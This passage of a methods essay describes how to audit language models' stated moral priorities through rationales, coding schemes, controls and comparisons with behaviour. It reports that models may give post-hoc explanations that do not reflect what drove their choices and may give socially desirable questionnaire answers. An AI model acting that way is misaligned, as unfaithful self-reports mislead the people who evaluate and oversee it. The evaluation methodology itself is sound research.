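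A high gain is therefore good evidence that an explanation reveals criteria that predict a model's other choices. The advantage of a model's own explanation over another model's is better evidence that the explanation is linked to the process that produced the choices, but this advantage is only a few percentage points.

### A proposed test for the moral sort

The same approach could show whether a model's 16 rationales reveal anything about the 124 statements between the extremes. A possible design has four steps:

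1. Show an observer all 140 statements in the order the model received them, and the 16 that the model placed at +4 and −4.
2. Have the observer guess which of two middle statements the model ranked higher, for a random sample of the 7,626 possible pairs.
3. Repeat the guesses with the model's 16 rationales added.
4. Repeat them with rationales that a different model has written for the same 16 placements.

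The first two steps matter because the placements alone are informative. An observer that sees two statements about physical safety at the top can guess that a third will rank fairly high. The rationales are useful only if they improve on such guesses. Showing the original list order lets the observer notice if a model favours early statements, and requiring an answer for every pair prevents the problem with declined guesses.

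Suppose the rationale for the civil liberties statement is that freedom must give way to safety. An observer could infer that the model ranks protecting children, even if that somewhat limits adult freedom, above protecting unpopular speech. The test would credit the rationale only if the model's ranking matched this inference. An observer couldn't infer this if the rationale were only that civil liberties were the least urgent of many good principles. "It promotes fairness" would probably get no credit, because it applies to so many statements.

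The fourth step is a stricter control than the one Mayne and colleagues used. They took their substitute explanations from models that had given the same answer. Two models are unlikely to choose the same 16 extremes, so the second model would have to justify placements it might never have made. If its rationales helped the observer just as much, the benefit would come from general knowledge of how moral positions fit together.

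For a model whose rankings vary, the observer should also predict runs other than the one that produced the rationales. This would show whether the reasons describe a lasting priority or one particular list. No observer can predict random variation, so the score needs a lower ceiling than 1. If *C* is the accuracy of an ideal observer that always names the more common order of each pair, the formula becomes

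adjusted gain = (*A₁* − *A₀*) / (*C* − *A₀*).

If accuracy were 0.60 without the rationales and 0.63 with them, and the ceiling *C* were 0.75, the adjusted gain would be 0.03/0.15, or 0.20. The original formula would give 0.075, which understates how much the rationales help. For the two Qwen3 models that repeated their rankings almost perfectly, *C* would be close to 1, so the two formulas would nearly agree.

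A rationale might also mention a middle statement, such as by saying that civil liberties matter less than keeping promises. A model that can see its finished ranking could copy such a comparison from the list. The researcher should score those pairs separately, because they show only that the model can read its own ranking, not that it has stated a general criterion. The thousands of pairs in one ranking aren't independent, so the researcher should calculate the margin of error from differences between runs and models.

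The 35 human sorts would allow the same test. People placed statements in columns without ordering them within a column, so there are 6,496 middle pairs to predict. The comparison would favour the people somewhat, because they could revise a sort while writing their reasons and the models could not.

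## How rationales can be used to audit stated priorities

An auditor can also learn from rationales without any prediction test, by sorting the reasons in many of them into categories and comparing the categories with the placements. This mainly shows a model's *stated priorities*, which are what it ranks highly or says it values when asked directly. Other evidence is needed to study its *revealed priorities*, which are what it favours in its choices across many cases.

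### Collecting the rationales

Sixteen rationales from one run are too few, because the next run may rank different statements highest and lowest. An auditor who runs ten replicates with each of four wordings of the ranking prompt, shuffling the list every time, would collect 640 rationales per model at 16 per run. Shuffling matters most for models like the two small Qwen3 models, whose ten replicates of one prompt were identical and so amount to a single observation.

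Different wordings of a ranking prompt should keep the question the same, because even a small addition can change more than the auditor intends. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026), models compared two answers that reached the same correct conclusion. The worse answer displayed citations but lacked a step in its supporting evidence, and both human annotators preferred the better answer in 91 of 100 pairs. With a plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always chose the better answer. When told to judge correctness first, then completeness, and to ignore citations and polish, it chose the better answer only 71.5% of the time and called the rest ties. Adding "ignore the order of the list" to a ranking prompt could also change more than the effect of order.

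Asking only about the extremes also creates a selection problem. If GPT-5.1 puts the civil liberties statement at −4 in three runs out of ten, the auditor gets reasons for it only from those three. Also asking about the same 20 statements in every run, wherever they land, would let the auditor see whether the model's reasons change when a statement moves.

### Building a coding scheme

Researchers build a coding scheme by reading a sample of the texts, listing the reasons they find, and defining a code for each. They then apply the codes to the rest of the texts. Two studies from 2024 did this with explanations by models that judged other models' answers.

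In *Language Model Council*, Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024) had 20 models judge one another's advice on personal conflicts. The judges wrote their explanations before their verdicts, so the explanations were not post-hoc rationales. The researchers read 50 explanations and drew up 38 codes for the reasons in them, such as "more practical". GPT-4o then applied the codes to 1,000 explanations, assigning an average of 4.5 per explanation. "More actionable" was the most common code, followed by "more comprehensive" and "more detailed".

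Zhao and colleagues only wanted a general picture, so they spot-checked GPT-4o's coding and did not measure its accuracy. Their list of codes included both "better structured" and "more structured", which mean nearly the same thing. The correlation between the two was only 0.584, so GPT-4o must often have assigned one without the other. An auditor should merge such codes before counting, or one theme will look like two smaller ones.

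On average, a judge kept its preference in only 49.2% of cases when the two responses swapped places, so the counts also include many verdicts that the order of the responses helped to decide. The common codes describe what judges cite in support of a verdict, whether or not the order influenced it.

In the other study, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) did use post-hoc rationales. They asked GPT-4 to choose between two answers to a question about diet or mental health, then explain the choice in two or three sentences. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists made and explained the same kind of choice. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians' overall preferences 64% of the time, while the dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time. For the psychologists, the figures were 60% and 72%.

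The explanations suggested why. GPT-4 and the experts both valued clarity, but GPT-4 tended to mean detail and thoroughness, while the experts meant short, simple language that a client could follow. Counting uses of the word "clarity" would have made them appear to agree. GPT-4 also did not mention harmful or inaccurate advice that the experts noticed immediately.

In the moral sort, one model might likewise use "fairness" to mean equal treatment under the rules, another equal shares, and another rewards that people have earned. Each meaning needs its own code. The scheme should also record whether a reason supports or criticises the statement, whether it calls a low-ranked principle harmful or just less urgent, and whether it describes the statement correctly.

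### Coding without sight of the placement

A coder who knows that a statement was placed at −4 is likely to read criticism into a neutral sentence. The auditor should therefore hide the column and rank, cut phrases such as "I placed this last", and mix the reasons from both ends. Coders can code each reason alone, then see the statement in a second pass to check for misreadings.

Many reasons will reveal whether the model ranked an item highest or lowest, so the auditor can ask coders to guess the placement from the reason alone. If they can't tell whether "this concerns fairness in society" was given for a top or bottom choice, the reason doesn't explain the placement.

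At least two people should code the same sample separately. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa,

*κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*),

where *pₒ* is the share of cases on which they agree and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, used GPT-4o to name the value behind each option in thousands of dilemmas from Reddit, then grouped the values into four broad categories. Two of the researchers independently assigned 458 of the values to the categories and agreed on 423, or 92.4%. Kappa was 0.896, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 27% agreement.

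The same researchers checked 800 of GPT-4o's original labels, and both accepted 92% of them. This test is easier to pass, because a person who sees a plausible label may accept it even if they would have chosen another. An auditor who uses a model as a coder should have people code a sample before they see the model's labels.

Kappa can be low even when coders usually agree, if one code is very common. Suppose two coders each find that 95 of 100 reasons for bottom placements cite harm, and they agree on 92 of the 100. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is only (0.92 − 0.905)/0.095, or about 0.16. Zhao, Wang and Chen avoid this problem with other measures, including one that equals 2*pₒ* − 1 and would give 0.84 here. But the low kappa is a useful warning. Each coder found five reasons that did not cite harm, but they agreed on only one, so the coding isn't good enough if these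 exceptions matter to the audit.

### Comparing the codes with the placements

How often a code appears means little without a baseline. More than half of the 140 statements have the fairness tag, so a model that only described the statements would mention fairness in about half its reasons. The auditor should compare the reasons given for top-ranked and bottom-ranked statements that have the tag, and separately count how often the model mentions fairness in its reasons for statements without the tag.

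Even a perfect match between a code and a placement can mislead, as word counts by Zhao, Wang and Chen show. They gave three judges pairs of answers with the same content, added citations and source labels to one answer in each pair, and searched the judges' reasons for words about sources.

| Judge | Chose the answer with citations | Reasons that mention sources when that answer won | Reasons that mention sources when the judge called a tie |
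|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.8% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.9% | 100% | 40.1% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 47.2% | 100% | 15.6% |

GPT-5.5 mentioned sources almost as often when it called a tie as it did in the cases counted in the third column, so that column alone would mislead readers into thinking the judges were reporting what had swayed them. The researchers distinguish noticing a cue from using it, and do not treat the word counts as proof that a cue caused a judgment.

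The researchers got their causal evidence by editing the answers. GPT-5.5 still preferred the labelled answer in 58.8% of comparisons when they added only source labels, and it preferred the shorter answer in 99.5% when they added only length. The judges identified the right cause in their reasons in this case, but the researchers needed the edits to find that out.

### What rationales show without any assumption of faithfulness

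The simplest use of a rationale is to catch a misreading. Suppose a model places in the lowest column the statement that people should not destroy others' property out of anger or revenge, and explains that destroying property in revenge is wrong. The model has judged the act instead of the principle, perhaps because the column is labelled "Extremely unacceptable". The explanation doesn't prove that the model made the same mistake while ranking, but it gives the auditor a reason to reword the statement without the "not" and run the ranking again. The 35 human participants' reasons could show whether any of them made this mistake too.

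A reason can also contradict its placement. For example, a model might rank the civil liberties statement at −4 but praise it in the reason, without suggesting that anything else mattered more. The models ranked a list of codes, so one possible explanation is that the model confused two of them. The rankings alone would never reveal this, because a list with two codes swapped passes every validity check.

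An auditor can also use a text search to find stock phrases. For example, a model might write "this principle is essential to social trust, but must be balanced against other values" about both its highest-ranked and lowest-ranked statements. The auditor can set such sentences aside because they don't explain why the model ranked one statement above the other. If most of a model's reasons are like this, its rationales give almost no information about its priorities, which is worth reporting.

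The norms a model cites also matter regardless of what produced its rankings. People who ask a chatbot for moral advice read its arguments, so an auditor might want to know that one model defends low placements by appealing to public safety and another by appealing to tradition.

Auditors can use recurring themes in the rationales to choose which edits to test. If "personal responsibility" keeps appearing in a model's reasons for low placements, they can first test edits related to it.

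### Claims and the evidence they need

An auditor can go wrong by inferring what a model cares about or will do from the reasons it cites. The table lists some claims about fairness and the evidence each would need.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "It cites fairness." | Coded reasons from several runs and wordings, with the coders' agreement |
| "It cites fairness to defend high placements in particular." | Reasons for fairness statements at low placements, to see whether it cites fairness there too |
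| "It ranks fairness highly." | Rankings that hold up when the auditor rewords the prompt and shuffles the list |
| "Fairness drives its ranking." | New rankings after edits that add fairness to a statement or remove it, with irrelevant edits as a control |
| "Its reasons report what drives its ranking." | A match, over many placements, between the reasons and the results of those edits |
| "It will act on fairness." | Choices in realistic tasks where fairness has a cost and the prompt doesn't mention it |

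Rationales alone can support only the first two claims. A model that fails one row of the table may still pass the rows below it. For example, it could treat people fairly in its work because of how its developers trained it for that work, even if fairness had no effect on how it ranked abstract statements.

### Two controls

Before giving a rationale much weight, an auditor should compare it with the same model's rationale for a different placement and with another model's rationale for the same placement.

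To audit model A's placement of the civil liberties statement at rank 137, the auditor opens a new conversation, shows A the complete ranking without saying who made it, and asks for a reason for that placement. The auditor then repeats the request in another new conversation with the ranking reversed, which puts the statement at rank 4. Finally, the auditor gives the original ranking and exactly the same request to B, a model from another family. The auditor doesn't say who made the ranking because models may defend a choice differently when they think it is their own, and uses new conversations because most models notice a false choice when they can check the transcript.

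Suppose the auditor collects 40 reasons in each condition and codes them. These results are invented:

| Who explains | Rank shown | Cites public safety | Cites protection from abuse of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 137 | 31 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| A | 4 | 2 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| B | 137 | 29 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

The auditor should check whether A's reasons for the reversed placement are as specific and confident as its reasons for the original one. If they are, A can defend either placement equally well, and its fluent defence of rank 137 is no evidence that it held those reasons when it ranked the statement. If A instead objects that rank 4 seems far too high, or gives vague reasons for it, its explanations depend at least partly on its own view of the statement.

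B's reasons closely resemble A's, although B did not make the ranking. The appeal to public safety therefore seems to be the usual defence of putting civil liberties near the bottom, rather than evidence about A in particular. The resemblance doesn't prove A's reason false, since public safety may have influenced A's ranking, and B may have guessed correctly or be sensitive to the same thing.

If only 8 of B's 40 reasons had mentioned public safety, A's emphasis on it would be more interesting. But models differ in style, and A might mention public safety whatever ranking it explains. To check, the auditor could have both models explain a ranking that B made. If A cites public safety there too, the emphasis reflects A's style of explanation rather than how it ranked the options.

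The rationales that A originally wrote after making its own ranking should be coded the same way. If they resemble the reasons A gives for an unattributed ranking, then having made the ranking had no visible effect on A's explanation.

### Whether stated priorities match conduct

Zheng and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether their rankings predict behaviour. Other researchers have compared what models say they value with what they choose, and mostly found large gaps.

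*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), by Shen and colleagues, compared models' stated values with the actions they chose in cultural and social scenarios. Alignment rates were mostly below 0.25 for GPT-3.5-turbo, and the highest was 0.653, for GPT-4o-mini. Both models are now old, and the researchers call for more validation before drawing firm conclusions.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions about principles and paired each with several concrete scenarios. For example, they asked whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, then asked the model to choose "she" or "he" for a nurse and for an engineer. They estimated the stated preference from ten paraphrases of the general question, and measured the gap as

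*D* = |*P*(principle | scenarios) − *P*(principle | general question)|.

*D* is 0 if the model follows a principle equally often in both settings, and 1 if it always follows the principle in one setting and never in the other. The average was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1 scored 1. The researchers recommend a new conversation for every prompt, because a model that can see its general answer tends to stay consistent with it.

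Some of these gaps are not inconsistencies. One general question is whether *people* value physical attractiveness over financial success when choosing a partner, while in its scenarios the model plays someone called Peter or Kate and chooses a partner. A model could truthfully say that people care most about looks and still have Peter choose the richer woman. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how the method of asking affects the measured gap between stated and revealed preferences.

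*Are We Aligned?* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) provides the closest case to the claims about fairness. Models chose the five most important of 12 values for responsible AI, and the eight most consistent models included fairness in 99% of runs. Those models then ranked concrete requirements for four software systems, such as a glucose monitor for people with diabetes. In these rankings, they gave fairness lower priority than before and placed performance first or second for three of the four systems.

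Yamani and colleagues also compared each value's rank in this task with how important the models had rated it for the same kind of system. The two ranks were within two places of each other in 151 of 192 cases, or about 79%. With only six values, two unrelated rankings would be that close about 67% of the time. They would match exactly about 17% of the time, and the models' ranks matched exactly in 17.7% of cases. The ratings were therefore a poor guide to the ranking of requirements.

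A lower rank for fairness doesn't necessarily contradict a model's stated priorities. Wrong readings from a glucose monitor endanger everyone who uses it, so a model that gives fairness high priority could still rank accuracy first. An auditor would have to vary how much is at stake for each value before concluding that the model no longer gives one of them the priority it stated.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave eight open-weight models standard questionnaires about values and personality. For a measure closer to everyday use, they also calculated how likely each model was to give each of 520 possible replies to real requests for advice or conversation. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how closely each reply matched their own thinking, which allowed researchers to link the replies to particular values and traits.

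| What the researchers compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two questionnaires about values | 0.74 |
| Values: long questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.31 |
| Values: short questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.28 |
| Two questionnaires about personality | 0.77 |
| Personality: long questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.26 |
| Personality: short questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.11 |

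In people, questionnaire scores helped predict which replies someone would identify with, so the two methods don't measure unrelated things. Song and colleagues think models recognise what a questionnaire item is about and give the socially desirable answer. When the researchers rewrote items to make the subject less obvious, the models' answers became less consistent. Statements about fair rules and civil liberties are just as easy to recognise, so rankings of them may have the same weakness.

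The low correlations may exaggerate the gap, however. The probability of a long reply depends on its wording as well as the values it expresses, and the models gave inconsistent scores to replies linked to the same value. That much noise would weaken the correlation with any other measure. The result is good evidence that a questionnaire can't replace observing a model's replies, but weaker evidence that the reply probabilities reveal the model's real values.

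The Reddit dilemmas show models' choices more cleanly, but they include no stated preference to compare those choices with. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash 5,728 dilemmas, such as whether to move to a city for a more fulfilling life or stay in a small town for stability. The models had to choose without explaining, and about 92.5% of their choices stayed the same when the options swapped places. All three models tended to favour exploration and growth over kindness and connection. If one of them also ranked care for others first in a moral sort, an auditor would have a clear mismatch to investigate.

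All these studies measure answers to prompts, and a model that chooses a value in an answer may not act on it. To test whether a model will act on fairness, an auditor might have it schedule hospital appointments in a case where the most efficient timetable gives people without cars the worst slots. The instructions would ask only for an efficient timetable.

### False reassurance or wasted information

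Some would say that auditors should not collect rationales at all. Sixteen sensible reasons make a ranking look carefully thought out, and a reader convinced by them may see no need for further tests. In a small experiment by Hong and Roth, people became much more confident after reading a model's explanations but hardly more accurate.

Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) offer some support for this worry in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*. They examined which qualities of a model's written reasoning best predicted whether people preferred it, using two datasets and four sets of ratings for each. Correctness was among the top five qualities in all eight analyses, completeness in seven, plausibility in five and faithfulness in only one. The questions were about mathematics and logic, where readers can often check the steps. Moral reasons usually give readers nothing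 to check, so plausibility may count for even more.

The raters could only guess at faithfulness from the text, so the result doesn't show that readers are indifferent to it. But the same limitation supports the sceptics, because even readers who care about faithfulness have no way to reward it.

Rationales are still worth keeping, because they can reveal a misread "not" or a swapped code that no stability score would pick up, and sixteen short reasons take less work to produce than dozens of new rankings. The sceptics' argument holds against presenting rationales as explanations of a ranking, but it has little force when auditors use them only to find errors and choose tests. A bad reason would then waste a test rather than lead to a wrong conclusion.

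Rationales can still falsely reassure an auditor who reads them but never runs the tests. One safeguard is to write down, before seeing any new rankings, what the model should do next if each rationale is right. Another is to publish rationales only beside the results of the two controls, so that readers see how well the model defended the opposite placement. An auditor with no budget for either should report only what the model cites.

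With access to the files that Zheng and colleagues kept, an auditor could do much of the first stage without new model runs. One run from each of the 12 models at each of the two temperatures would provide 384 reasons. A coder who spent a minute on each could check them all for misreadings, contradictions and stock phrases in about six and a half hours.
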